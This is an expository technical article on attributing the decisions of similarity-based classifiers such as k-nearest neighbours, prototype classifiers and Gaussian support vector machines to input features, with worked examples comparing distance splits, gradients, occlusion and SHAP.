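# Attributing a similarity-based classifier's decision to individual input features, and testing the attribution

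## What is a similarity-based classifier, and why ask which features decided?

A similarity-based classifier is a model that labels a new case by comparing it with stored, labelled examples. A hospital might use one to compare a new patient with earlier patients and predict the diagnosis that most of the similar patients received. Similarity-based classifiers include k-nearest neighbours, nearest-prototype classifiers and support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel. These models are old and fairly simple. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2025) describes them as still widely used in science and industry, and often the best available method for tabular data, where deep neural networks sometimes struggle.

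The stored examples that a new case resembled are easy to look up, but it is harder to tell which of its properties made it resemble them. The patient may match the earlier patients in age, in blood pressure, or in forty laboratory values that each contribute a little. Feature attribution tries to show which properties mattered by giving each one a score. A doctor could use the scores to check whether the prediction rests on anything medically sensible. Researchers also use them to learn about the data. For example, Bley and colleagues trained a classifier on white wines and then examined how sugar, salt and acidity counted for or against a high quality rating.

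### Features, distances and similarities

A feature is one measured property of a case, such as a patient's age. A case with $d$ features is a list of $d$ numbers, $x=(x_1,\dots,x_d)$. The query is the case whose predicted label we want to explain, and $u$ is a stored example.

A distance is a number that grows as two cases become less alike. Three common ones are:

- Euclidean distance, the length of the straight line between two points: $d_2(x,u)=\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i-u_i)^2}$, also written $\|x-u\|$.
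- City-block distance, the sum of the separate differences: $d_1(x,u)=\sum_i |x_i-u_i|$.
- Hamming distance, the number of features on which the two cases differ. It suits yes-or-no features.

If two fruits differ by 3 units in width and 4 units in weight, their Euclidean distance is 5, their city-block distance is 7 and their Hamming distance is 2. Recording the weight in grams instead of kilograms would make it dominate the first two distances, so practitioners usually rescale the features first. Bley and colleagues gave every feature a mean of zero and a variance of one before training.

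Unlike distance, similarity is high for cases that are alike. A kernel is a function that turns two inputs into a similarity score and meets certain mathematical conditions. The Gaussian kernel for two cases $x$ and $u$ is $\exp(-\gamma\|x-u\|^2)$. It equals 1 when the cases coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the positive number $\gamma$ sets how fast it falls.

Similarity does not have to be computed from features. *Similarity-based Classification* (Chen, Garcia and colleagues, 2009) defines the field in terms of pairwise similarities, and its examples include the travel time between two places and the number of steps needed to convert one sequence into another. A classifier can work from a table of such numbers without access to the features behind them. Feature attribution, however, requires a similarity that the model computes from features.

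### Three decision rules

Suppose there are two classes, with labels $+1$ and $-1$, and stored examples $u_1,\dots,u_n$ with labels $y_1,\dots,y_n$.

A k-nearest-neighbour classifier finds the $k$ stored examples closest to the query and predicts the label that most of them carry. Stanford HAI's *What is a k-Nearest Neighbors (k-NN)?* illustrates this with a piece of fruit that might be an apple or an orange: the algorithm finds the $k$ fruits in memory most like it in size, colour and weight, and goes by what those turned out to be. In symbols, the predicted label is the sign of

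$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell\in N_k(x)} y_\ell ,$$

where $N_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ nearest examples. Every neighbour has one vote, however close or far it is.

A nearest-prototype classifier replaces the stored data with a small set $W$ of representative points, each with a class label $c(w)$. The query gets the label of the closest one:

$$\hat y(x)=c(w^*),\qquad w^*=\arg\min_{w\in W} d(x,w).$$

The simplest version uses the average of each class as its prototype. Learning vector quantization instead learns where to put the prototypes. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) call it the foundational method in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*.

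The Gaussian support vector machine weighs similarities where k-nearest neighbours counts heads. Its label is the sign of

$$f(x)=\sum_{\ell} y_\ell\,\alpha_\ell \exp(-\gamma\|x-u_\ell\|^2)+\theta .$$

Training sets the weights $\alpha_\ell$ and the offset $\theta$. In many applications, it gives most examples a weight of zero. The examples with positive weights are the support vectors. They all contribute to the decision, but those far from the input being classified contribute very little.

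### The label, the vote and the margin

"Why did the model decide this?" can refer to at least three quantities. The first is the label, which takes only two values. The second is the vote count, for example two neighbours against one. The third is the margin, which is how much closer the query lies to the deciding examples of one class than to those of the other. For k-nearest neighbours, identifying the deciding examples takes a little work.

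Let $k$ be odd and write $q=(k+1)/2$, the smallest number of votes that makes a majority. The label then depends only on which class has the closer $q$-th nearest example. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* by growing a ball around the query until it contains $q$ examples of one class. The other class then has at most $q-1$ examples inside. Since $k=2q-1$, the first class holds $q$ of the $k$ places and leaves only $q-1$ for the other, so the first class wins. If both classes reach $q$ at the same radius, Barceló and colleagues settle the tie in favour of the positive class.

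Bley and colleagues prove the same fact by algebra and get a formula for the margin out of it:

$$g(x)=\big(d^{-}_{(q)}\big)^2-\big(d^{+}_{(q)}\big)^2 ,$$

where $d^{+}_{(q)}$ is the Euclidean distance to the $q$-th nearest positive example and $d^{-}_{(q)}$ the distance to the $q$-th nearest negative one. The sign of $g$ is the label. (For a query with a negative label one flips the sign, so that the margin counts in favour of the predicted class.)

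As an invented example, suppose $k=3$, so $q=2$, with positive examples at distances 1, 2 and 3 from the query and negative ones at 1.5, 2.5 and 4. The three nearest are positive, negative and positive, so the label is positive by two votes to one. The margin is the squared distance to the second-nearest negative example minus the squared distance to the second-nearest positive one, or $2.5^2-2^2=2.25$. If the second negative example moves in to 2.1, the vote stays the same but the margin drops to 0.41. If it moves to 1.9, the margin becomes $-0.39$ and the label flips to negative, by two votes to one. The nearest positive example could be anywhere between 0 and 2 without changing the label or the margin.

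So the closest neighbour does not necessarily determine the decision. More than two stored examples matter in general, because which examples hold rank $q$ depends on all the distances, and changing one feature of the query can change the ranks. The result is also specific to two classes, because with three classes and $k=7$, a class can win without a majority, by three votes to two and two.

For a nearest-prototype classifier, the deciding examples are the closest prototype of each class. Papers measure the margin between them in several ways. *FairGLVQ* (2024) uses the relative difference between the two distances, which lies between $-1$ and 1. To study robustness, Khan and colleagues use the margin to bound how far an input can move before its label changes. With an ordinary distance, the bound follows from the triangle inequality. If the rival prototype is farther from the query than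 the closest prototype by $m$, no shift of the query shorter than $m/2$ can change the label.

The support vector machine has a graded output already, but $f(x)$ is a poor measure of how clear the decision is. Let $S_+$ and $S_-$ be the total weighted similarity to each class, and leave the offset aside. Then $f=S_+-S_-$, whereas the margin that Bley and colleagues derive comes to

$$g(x)=\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{S_+}{S_-}.$$

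$f$ and $g$ have the same sign. Suppose each class has one support vector with weight 1, at the distances 2 and 2.5 from the example above, and $\gamma=3$. Then $f$ is about 0.000006, which looks like a near tie, while $g$ is again 2.25. An attribution that divides up $f$ therefore explains a different number from one that divides up $g$, even though the model and its prediction are the same.

### Are the neighbours already an explanation?

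Many researchers regard these models as interpretable without further work. Nearest-neighbour methods provide evidence for a decision by showing the neighbours, according to *Explaining the Success of Nearest Neighbor Methods in Prediction* (2025), which cites healthcare as a field where software has to meet a high burden of proof. If a validation case gets the wrong label, a practitioner can also look at its neighbours to see why they have wrong labels, and often get a clue to a better feature space or distance function.

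Another argument is psychological, since people often handle a new situation by recalling a similar old one. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) cites user studies in which people generally found similar examples more convincing than other kinds of explanation. This doesn't show whether the people who were convinced understood what the model did. But k-nearest neighbours, at least, does decide by a vote of the similar examples, unlike a neural network whose decision is explained with similar cases it didn't use.

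The main objection concerns what the examples leave out. Barceló and colleagues distinguish a "data perspective", which identifies the training examples behind a classification, from a "feature perspective", which identifies how the query's own values affected it. They argue that the data perspective becomes impractical when each example has hundreds or thousands of features of unclear relative importance. One of their illustrations is a classifier that separates handwritten 4s from 9s. The nearest neighbour of a test image is another 4, but each image has 784 pixels, and putting the two side by side does not show which pixels kept the test image away from the 9s. (Their own remedy is to look for sets of features that suffice for the label, and for the smallest changes that would reverse it.)

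People may also draw the wrong lesson from an example. Poché and colleagues describe a case where two objects are both red and round, and the viewer assumes that colour made them similar when the model had used shape. In *Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers*, Card, Zhang and Smith (2019) present a model built around stored examples. A neural network turns each input into a vector, its embedding, and the model predicts from a weighted sum over training examples in that space. The weights account completely for the prediction, but they acknowledge that it remains difficult to explain why the model weighted the examples as it did.

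The objection is weaker when there are few features. If a fruit is described only by its size, colour and weight, anyone can compare the neighbours by eye. But even with few features, when all $k$ neighbours belong to the same class, the display contains no example of the other class, although the label depends on a comparison between the two. In *Beyond single-model XAI*, Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) accept that the reasoning by distance is easy to follow but find it harder to say which features were most influential. When all the neighbours share a class, they bring in neighbours from the opposing class to find out.

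### What a list of feature scores has to specify

A local attribution is a list of scores, one per feature, for a single prediction. A global explanation, by contrast, describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. In this report, a score is positive if the feature supports the predicted class and negative if it opposes it. For a fruit that the model labels an orange, the scores might be colour $+2$, size $+0.5$ and weight $-0.3$, meaning that the weight counted slightly towards apple.

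Such scores need a reference, the input against which a feature's contribution is measured. A man of 1.85 metres is tall compared with the average adult but short compared with a professional basketball team, and his height alone does not determine which comparison is right. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list the usual choices of reference: all zeros, the population average, a sample from the training data, or an input made for the purpose, such as a blurred copy of an image. Zero is not a neutral value for a feature such as blood pressure. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that tabular data rarely has a neutral reference, and that changing the reference from zero to the mean or median can fundamentally change the attribution.

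Many methods also need a removal rule, which defines what it means for a feature to be absent. To measure a goalkeeper's worth to a football team, for example, one could have the team play on with ten, send on an average substitute, or train as a team of ten from the start of the season. Each trial would give a different answer. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods vary in a similar way. Some replace the feature with a neutral value, some average the output over many possible values, and some train separate models without it.

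With a distance, we can also drop the feature's term from the sum. For k-nearest neighbours, this is equivalent to training without the feature if $k$ and the scaling of the other features stay fixed, because training only stores the examples. For a support vector machine it is not equivalent, because the weights $\alpha_\ell$ were learned with the feature present. Replacing the query's value with the average keeps the term in the distance and brings the query closer to stored examples with average values of that feature. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions of this kind, and that authors should report them along with the scores.

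Faithfulness is the degree to which the scores reflect what the model used. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) contrasts it with plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. An employer who rejects an applicant because of her accent, but tells her that she lacked experience, has given a plausible but unfaithful explanation. Researchers have to test faithfulness indirectly in language models because the process behind an output is hard to observe. A list of feature scores can be unfaithful even for k-nearest neighbours, where anyone can recompute every distance and check the vote by hand. For example, with two classes and $k=5$, the label depends on which class's third-closest example is nearer, so scores computed from the closest example of each class describe the wrong comparison.

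## How can a difference in distance be divided among the features?

Squared Euclidean distance is a sum with one term per feature, so the difference between two squared distances is one too. Take a query $x$, a stored example $p$ of the predicted class and a stored example $n$ of the other class. Their margin is

$$\|x-n\|^2-\|x-p\|^2=\sum_i s_i,\qquad s_i=(x_i-n_i)^2-(x_i-p_i)^2 .$$

The score $s_i$ is positive if the query is closer to $p$ than to $n$ on feature $i$, and negative if it is closer to $n$. The scores add up to the margin with nothing left over. Here is an invented example with three features:

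| Feature | $x$ | $p$ | $n$ | $(x_i-n_i)^2$ | $(x_i-p_i)^2$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Total | | | | 9 | 2 | 7 |

The query matches $p$ on feature 1 and $n$ on the other two. Feature 1 still outweighs the other two combined, because the query differs from $n$ by 3 units on that feature, which squares to 9. With city-block distance, the scores would be $(3,-1,-1)$ and the margin would be only 1.

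If we leave feature 1 out of the distance, the margin falls by exactly 9, to $-2$, and the label flips. Leaving out feature 2 raises the margin by 1, whether or not feature 3 is still there. This holds as long as $p$ and $n$ stay the deciding examples. (Squared distance can also be read as a log-likelihood, but the arithmetic needs no probabilities.)

Bley and colleagues write the margin of such a pair in a form that shows what the scores use as their reference. Let $m=(p+n)/2$ be the midpoint between the two examples. Then

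$$s_i=2\,(p_i-n_i)(x_i-m_i).$$

The squares of $x_i$ have cancelled, so each score changes linearly with the query's value and is zero when that value lies halfway between $p_i$ and $n_i$. The midpoint is therefore the reference. If we used all zeros instead, we would measure how the margin changes as each feature moves from 0 to its actual value. The margin at zero is 9 and the three changes are $-6$, $0$ and $4$, which again gives 7. But feature 1 now counts against the label, because a value of 0 would have favoured $p$ even more than a value of 1 does. Both lists account for the margin exactly, so exactness alone doesn't show which list is right.

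Machine learning researchers used this split long before they used it to explain predictions. Kira and Rendell (1992), in *The Feature Selection Problem*, introduced the Relief algorithm for choosing relevant features. As Urbanowicz, Meeker and colleagues (2017) describe in *Relief-Based Feature Selection*, Relief picks training examples at random and, for each one, finds the nearest example of the same class and the nearest of the other class. It divides the differences in each feature by that feature's range and squares them, then adds the result for the other-class example and subtracts the result for the same-class one. Later versions use absolute differences, which did not significantly change the results in experiments. Relief averages these scores into one weight per feature for the whole dataset, whereas a local attribution scores each case separately. A feature that strongly supports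 the label in half the cases and strongly opposes it in the other half can therefore end up with a Relief weight near zero.

### Averaging over several neighbours

Vascotto and colleagues apply the same idea to k-nearest neighbours, but with several examples from each class. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Predict the query's class $c$ with the k-nearest-neighbour model.
2. Find the $k_e$ training examples of class $c$ closest to the query, and the $k_e$ closest examples of the other class. The number $k_e$ is a separate setting from $k$.
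3. For each feature, average the distance between the query and the examples in each set. This gives two lists, $D_c$ and $D_{\neg c}$.
4. Subtract them to get $e=D_{\neg c}-D_c$.
5. Divide $e$ by its length, so that its squared entries add up to 1.

The pseudocode does not specify whether the distance on a single feature is squared or absolute. With $k_e=1$ and squared differences, the example gives $(9,-1,-1)$ after step 4 and about $(0.99,-0.11,-0.11)$ after step 5. With absolute differences, the final scores are about $(0.90,-0.30,-0.30)$, so the opposing features' scores are almost three times as large in magnitude.

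The vote also depends on a different comparison from the one between averages. Let $k=3$, and suppose the two closest positive examples lie at squared distances 5 and 6, and the two closest negative examples at 1 and 7. The three nearest examples are one negative and two positive, so the model predicts the positive class. But with $k_e=2$, the average squared distance is 5.5 to the positive examples and 4 to the negative ones, so the scores after step 4 add up to $4-5.5=-1.5$, which counts against the predicted class. Scores from the second-nearest example of each class would add up to the actual margin, $7-6=1$.

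Step 5 keeps the signs, the ranking and the ratios between scores, but it discards the size of the margin. A query with scores $(9,-1,-1)$ and one with scores $(0.09,-0.01,-0.01)$ get the same final list, although the second query is almost a tie. The scaled scores also no longer add up to the margin. Vascotto and colleagues scale the list to average it with attributions for a random forest and a neural network, which requires a common scale because the scores have different units. For explaining a single k-nearest-neighbour decision, reporting the unscaled scores as well would be more informative. Vascotto and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on $k_e$ and produces explanations that vary too much.

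### Units and learned weights

A split is exact only for the distance that the model uses, which depends on the features' units. If feature 1 of the example were in units ten times as large, its differences would be a tenth as large and its score would fall from 9 to 0.09. The margin would become $-1.91$, and the model would predict the other class.

Rescaling the features removes this dependence on units, but different methods of rescaling can give different scores. *Mathematical Formulation and Comparative Performance Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2026), on predicting which land suits maize, uses potassium in milliequivalents per 100 grams and rainfall in millimetres, and rescales every feature to run from 0 to 1 before training. Others divide each feature by its standard deviation. With the 0 to 1 method, one extremely wet site would stretch the range of rainfall and shrink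 rainfall's score for every other query. In a large dataset, that site would have less effect on the standard deviation.

Accuracy can show that some scaling is necessary, but it often can't determine which distance to use. In a benchmark on ten datasets, *EasyClassifier* (2026) found no significant difference between six distances once the features had appropriate scales. Without scaling, the accuracy of Euclidean k-nearest neighbours fell to 67.4% on wine data. The Hassanat distance, which limits how much any one feature can add, reached 95.8% on the same unscaled columns. It is also a sum over features, so its margins divide exactly among them, but the resulting scores are different.

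Vascotto and colleagues gave each category of a feature such as occupation its own column of zeros and ones. Two people with different occupations therefore differ in two columns, which adds 2 to their squared distance before any further scaling. The score for occupation as a whole is the sum of its columns' scores.

A model can also learn how much each feature should count. Multiplying the squared difference on feature $i$ by a weight $\lambda_i$ also multiplies that feature's score by $\lambda_i$. In *Interpretable Locally Adaptive Nearest Neighbors*, Göpfert, Wersing and Hammer (2021) gave every training example its own weights for measuring distances to it. Each neighbour's vote is proportional to the inverse of its distance. During training, if a neighbour has the correct label, the algorithm raises its weights on features where the two cases are close. If the label is wrong, the algorithm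 raises the weights on features where they differ, which increases the neighbour's distance.

Göpfert and colleagues tested this on 14 datasets with $k=5$. Accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.90 on radar measurements of the ionosphere and from 0.82 to 0.88 on adrenal tumours, but fell from 0.95 to 0.94 on breast cancer. They explained a prediction using the weights of the $k$ neighbours that produced it.

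These weights alone don't give an attribution. A large weight means that a difference on that feature adds a lot to the distance, but a feature contributes nothing to the margin if the query has the same value as both $p$ and $n$. Multiplying each squared difference by its weight, then subtracting the result for $p$ from the result for $n$, gives each feature a score, and the scores add up to the difference between the two weighted distances. However, a score can come entirely from the difference in weights. If the query differs by 2 from both examples on some feature, and the weight is 3 at $n$ and 1 at $p$, the score is $3\cdot 4-1\cdot 4=8$, even though the query is no more like $p$ than like $n$ on that feature.

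### When features share a term

A Mahalanobis distance takes pairs of features into account. With $\delta=x-u$, its square is

$$\delta^\top\Lambda\,\delta=\sum_j\sum_k \Lambda_{jk}\,\delta_j\,\delta_k ,$$

where the matrix $\Lambda$ holds a weight for every pair. The terms with $j=k$ belong to one feature each, but those with $j\neq k$ belong to two, and the formula alone does not determine how to divide them.

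*Multivariate outlier explanations using Shapley values and Mahalanobis distances* (Mayrhofer and Filzmoser, 2022) solves this problem for the distance between a case and the population mean. It uses the Shapley value, which is a feature's average effect over all orders in which the features could be added, and treats a feature as absent by setting it to its mean. The score of feature $k$ is then $\delta_k\sum_j\Lambda_{jk}\delta_j$, so two features that share a term each get half of it.

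For example, a person might be two standard deviations above average in weight and one above in height, in a population where the two have a correlation of 0.8. The squared distance from the mean is then 5. Height contributes 2.78 if we add it first but $-6.11$ if we add it after weight, because a heavy person is less unusual if they are also tall. Averaging over the two orders gives height a score of $-1.67$ and weight a score of 6.67. So a feature can have a negative score even when its value differs from the mean. For a classifier, we can split the distances to $n$ and $p$ in this way and subtract one set of scores from the other.

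Some prototype classifiers learn the matrix $\Lambda$ from data. *Discriminative Subspace Emersion from learning feature relevances across different populations* (2025) uses each feature's diagonal entry in this matrix as its relevance. In the height and weight example, both diagonal entries are 2.78, so the two features would have equal relevance, although one raises this person's distance and the other lowers it.

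The square root in plain Euclidean distance causes a different problem, because the effect of leaving out a feature depends on which others have already been left out. In the three-feature example, the plain distances are 3 and $\sqrt2$, which differ by about 1.59. Leaving out feature 2 raises this difference by 0.41, and then leaving out feature 3 raises it by another 1, although the two features have identical squared differences. Dividing the scores $(9,-1,-1)$ by the sum of the two distances still gives scores that add up to the difference, $(2.04,-0.23,-0.23)$. Splitting each distance in proportion to its squared differences before subtracting gives $(3,-0.71,-0.71)$, which also adds up to the difference. Since taking square roots does not change which example is closer, explaining the squared margin is simpler.

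Cosine similarity is the sum of the products $x_iu_i$, divided by the lengths of both vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, split it into one contribution per dimension:

$$\frac{x_i\,u_i}{\|x\|\,\|u\|}.$$

In the example, the query's cosine similarity is 0.94 to $p$ and 0.80 to $n$, so $p$ is again the closer match. Subtracting the contributions gives scores of about $(-0.27,\,0,\,0.41)$. Feature 1 now has the only negative score, although it was the only feature that supported the label under squared distance. The zero for feature 2 is also misleading. The query's value there is 0, so the product is zero, but $p$'s value of 1 increases $p$'s length, which is in the denominator of all its contributions. Without feature 2, the similarity to $p$ would be 0.99.

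Timkey and van Schijndel applied the split to the internal vectors of language models. In one layer of the model XLNet, a single dimension out of 768 accounted for 99.6% of the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words. Standardising every dimension brought the similarities closer to human judgements. When the researchers set dimensions to zero one at a time, the dimensions that dominated the original similarities did not dominate the models' predictions. So the split can correctly identify which dimensions produced a similarity score without showing which ones the language model relies on. A classifier that decides by this cosine similarity is different, because the score is part of its decision.

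### Explaining a similarity and explaining a class

Knowing why two cases are similar may not explain the label, because a class decision also needs something to compare them with. For example, if the query and $p$ have the same body temperature, this helps to make them similar. But if $n$ has that temperature too, body temperature does not help to separate the classes, and its score is zero.

Dividing a single distance among the features also gives no credit to a feature that matches. The query and $p$ have the same value for feature 1 in the example, so that feature adds 0 to their distance. Its score of 9 comes entirely from the comparison with $n$.

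In *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners*, Natesan Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2022) fit a Mahalanobis distance to the model's output around a pair of cases. They chose this over a weighted sum of the values in both cases because such a sum has no terms like $(x_i-u_i)^2$, which depend on both cases at once. For two sentences that differ only in whether a man plays a harp or a keyboard, each of the two words adds to the distance, and a negative term shared by the words offsets part of it. They suggest that the shared term is negative because both are musical instruments.

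The explanation should also use the same similarity as the model. *SPINEX-Clustering* (Naser and Naser, 2024) describes a clustering method that can compare cases by correlation, but its analysis of feature contributions uses absolute differences. The cases $(1,2,3)$ and $(11,12,13)$ have a correlation of 1 but differ by 10 on every feature, so the differences would make them look far apart.

A random forest, which predicts by combining many decision trees, may have no distance to divide among the features. The usual measure of similarity between two cases, called proximity, depends on how often they end up in the same leaf (final node) of a tree. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (Rosaler, Vamvourellis and Desai, 2023) uses the fact that a forest's prediction can be rewritten exactly as a sum of the training labels weighted by proximities, which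 makes the forest a kind of weighted nearest-neighbour model.

Kuchar (2026), in *RFX-Fuse*, proposes "proximity importance" to explain this similarity. For case $i$ and feature $k$, the method takes the trees that did not use $i$ in training and that predict it correctly. It replaces the value of feature $k$ with that of a randomly chosen case and counts how often $i$ moves to another leaf:

$$\Pi_{ik}=\frac{\text{number of these trees in which } i \text{ changes leaf}}{\text{number of these trees}} .$$

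Kuchar contrasts proximity importance with prediction importance, which measures how the same replacement affects accuracy. The two can differ because a case can change leaf and still get the same prediction. In credit data, the number of credit cards strongly affected how the forest grouped borrowers but weakly predicted default. For the film *The Matrix*, prediction importance ranked drama third, although the film is not a drama. Proximity importance ranked science fiction third and action fourth.

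Proximity importance shows which features keep a case in its leaves. Its formula doesn't include a second case, so a film gets the same scores whichever neighbour we compare it with. The scores therefore don't show which features the film shares with a particular neighbour. They also have no sign and involve no example of another class, so they don't show why the film got one label over another.

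Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Alike Parts*, try to connect the two questions. They compute feature scores for a model's prediction on the query and on its nearest prototype, then rescale both lists, multiply them feature by feature and highlight the features with above-average products. For one apple in a dataset on fruit quality, this selects size, sweetness and ripeness. These features matter to both predictions, but the method never compares the apple's size with the prototype's, so size could be highlighted as an "alike part" even if the two differ greatly in size. The rescaling in this example also squares the scores, so a feature that supports one prediction and opposes the other can count as shared.

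## What do general-purpose explanation methods see in a nearest-neighbour vote?

Splitting a distance among the features requires knowing which distance the model uses. General-purpose explanation methods only need to run the classifier on altered copies of the query, or take its gradient, so the same software works for a neural network, a random forest or k-nearest neighbours. Bley and colleagues cite engineers who used one such method, SHAP, with k-nearest neighbours and support vector machines to study faults in industrial bearings. They also cite similar work in chemistry, finance and seismology.

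### Label, vote share or margin

The user first has to choose which output to explain. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, allows either the probability of a class or a yes-or-no indicator for it. For k-nearest neighbours, the "probability" is usually the share of the $k$ neighbours that belong to the class.

*Census income classification with scikit-learn*, an example in SHAP's documentation, explains this vote share for a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model uses the default of five neighbours, so the share can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. The example does not use log-odds, the usual choice for probabilities, because a unanimous vote makes them infinite.

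The vote share is coarse, but it was enough to expose a fault planted in this data. The code multiplies the numbers that represent occupations by 1,000, which makes occupation dominate the distance. Occupation also dominated the explanations of 1,000 predictions. After the features were standardised and the model was retrained, marital status had the largest average effect.

Standard software doesn't return the margin, so users who want to explain it must compute it themselves. Unlike the label and the vote share, the margin changes continuously as the query moves, which greatly affects several of the methods below.

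### Gradients

The gradient of an output $f$ lists how fast it changes as each feature changes. Gradient times input multiplies each entry by the feature's value:

$$a_i=x_i\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

If we move a query very slightly, it normally keeps the same $k$ neighbours, so the label and vote share stay the same and the gradient is zero. At points where a neighbour is replaced and the vote changes, the output jumps and has no gradient. Gradient times input therefore gives every feature either a score of zero or no score.

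Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, got around this by explaining a smooth imitation of the vote. They first let the trained classifier label the training examples $u_\ell$. They then estimated the probability of class $c$ at any point $x$ from the examples with that label:

$$\hat p(c\mid x)=\frac{\sum_{\ell:\,\hat y(u_\ell)=c}\exp(-\|x-u_\ell\|^2/2\sigma^2)}{\sum_\ell \exp(-\|x-u_\ell\|^2/2\sigma^2)}.$$

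This function has a useful gradient in most places. They tried it on 150 iris flowers, using $k=4$ to separate versicolor from setosa and virginica. The best width, $\sigma=0.26$, gave an imitation with 3% error. Its gradients showed that setosa differs from versicolor in having smaller petals, and virginica in having larger ones.

The imitation uses only the labels from the classifier. Baehrens and colleagues point out that two classifiers that agree on all labels get exactly the same explanation. A model with $k=3$ and one with $k=7$ could therefore get identical scores even though different neighbours decide their votes.

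A Gaussian support vector machine is already smooth, but its gradient can still mislead. Suppose there is one feature and two support vectors with weight 1, a positive one at 0 and a negative one at 3. With $\gamma=1$ and no offset, the output is

$$f(x)=e^{-x^2}-e^{-(x-3)^2}.$$

At the query $x=0$, the output is about 0.9999 and the gradient is about $-0.0007$. Such a small gradient makes the feature look almost irrelevant, although it is the only feature and moving it past 1.5 flips the label. Researchers call this saturation, meaning that the output has levelled off near the stored example. At $x=-1$ the gradient is about $+0.74$, which wrongly implies that raising $x$, and so moving towards the boundary, would make the positive label safer. Baehrens and colleagues describe the same reversal for points outside the clusters of training data. The margin, $9-6x$, avoids both problems here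 because its slope is $-6$ everywhere.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with saturation by adding up gradients along a straight line from a reference input $r$ to the query:

$$a_i=(x_i-r_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\big(r+t(x-r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The line from the reference to the query crosses the steep part of the function even if the query lies on a flat part. For a continuous function whose gradients can be integrated, the scores add up to $f(x)-f(r)$. In the Gaussian example, a reference of 1.5, where the output is zero, gives the feature a score of 0.9999. A reference of 0 would give it a score of zero, because the reference would equal the query.

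The software replaces the integral with a sum over points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues report using 20 to 300 model calls, while Bley and colleagues used ten steps from the origin to explain support vector machines.

None of this helps with a vote, however many steps we take. The gradient is zero on both sides of each jump, so the integral is zero even if the label changes between the reference and the query. The guarantee about the sum doesn't hold because the vote isn't a continuous function.

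### Replacing one feature at a time

Occlusion replaces one feature with a reference value and measures the change in the output:

$$a_i=f(x)-f(x_1,\dots,r_i,\dots,x_d).$$

It needs no gradient and can take large steps, but it fails when features are redundant. For example, suppose a nearest-neighbour classifier with $k=1$ stores two examples, $p=(0,0)$ with label $+1$ and $n=(2,2)$ with label $-1$. The query is $x=(0,0)$, and the replacement value is 1.5 for both features.

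| Input | Squared distance to $p$ | Squared distance to $n$ | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 8 | $+1$ |
| $(1.5,0)$ | 2.25 | 4.25 | $+1$ |
| $(0,1.5)$ | 2.25 | 4.25 | $+1$ |
| $(1.5,1.5)$ | 4.5 | 0.5 | $-1$ |

Replacing either feature alone leaves the label unchanged, so occlusion gives both features a score of 0. But replacing both flips the label, because either feature is enough to keep the query closer to $p$.

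With a replacement value of 2.5, replacing either feature alone flips the label, so occlusion gives each feature a score of 2. These scores add up to 4, but replacing both features changes the output by only 2.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) illustrates the problem with a small neural network whose output stops rising once its two inputs add up to 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either to 0 doesn't change the output, and the gradient is also zero. Real data can have many more overlapping features. In images, for example, a single pixel rarely decides which stored picture is closest. Bley and colleagues suggest that occlusion did poorly on k-nearest neighbours in their experiments because single replacements could not change the vote.

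### SHAP and its background data

The obvious remedy is to replace features in combination. According to Baehrens and colleagues, Štrumbelj and Kononenko had already proposed in 2008 to compare predictions for every subset of features, and they applied the idea to k-nearest neighbours among other models. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) introduced SHAP, which bases its scores on Shapley values. Since the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, general-purpose software usually samples them. One way to do this is as follows:

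1. Draw a row from a set of background data, and a random order of the features.
2. Run the model on the background row.
3. Change the features to the query's values one at a time, in that order. Credit each feature with the change in the output that follows.
4. Repeat this many times and average each feature's credits.

In the example with $p$ and $n$, let the background be the single row $(1.5,1.5)$, which has label $-1$. Whichever feature changes first moves the label to $+1$ and gets a credit of 2, and the other gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 1. If we code the label as 0 or 1, each score is 0.5.

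Random sampling can upset this balance. Bley and colleagues used ten random orders. If feature 1 happens to come first in seven of ten, the scores are 1.4 and 0.6. A split at least this uneven would occur in about a third of runs. (Even so, sampled SHAP did better than occlusion on ten of their eleven datasets for k-nearest neighbours, in a test that removes the highest-ranked features.)

KernelSHAP, another version, draws random sets of features to keep from the query and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. As Sarpong and Commey set out, a set of $s$ features out of $d$ gets the weight

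$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

With 12 features, a set of one or eleven features counts 252 times as much as a set of six. Fitting the model to all possible sets would give the exact Shapley values, and fitting it to a sample of sets gives an estimate.

The scores also depend on the background data, even when the model, the query and the prediction stay the same. If the background row is $(0.9,0.9)$, no combination flips the label and both scores are 0. If it is $(2.5,0)$, feature 1 gets 2 and feature 2 gets 0. A background with both rows gives the average scores, 1 and 0.

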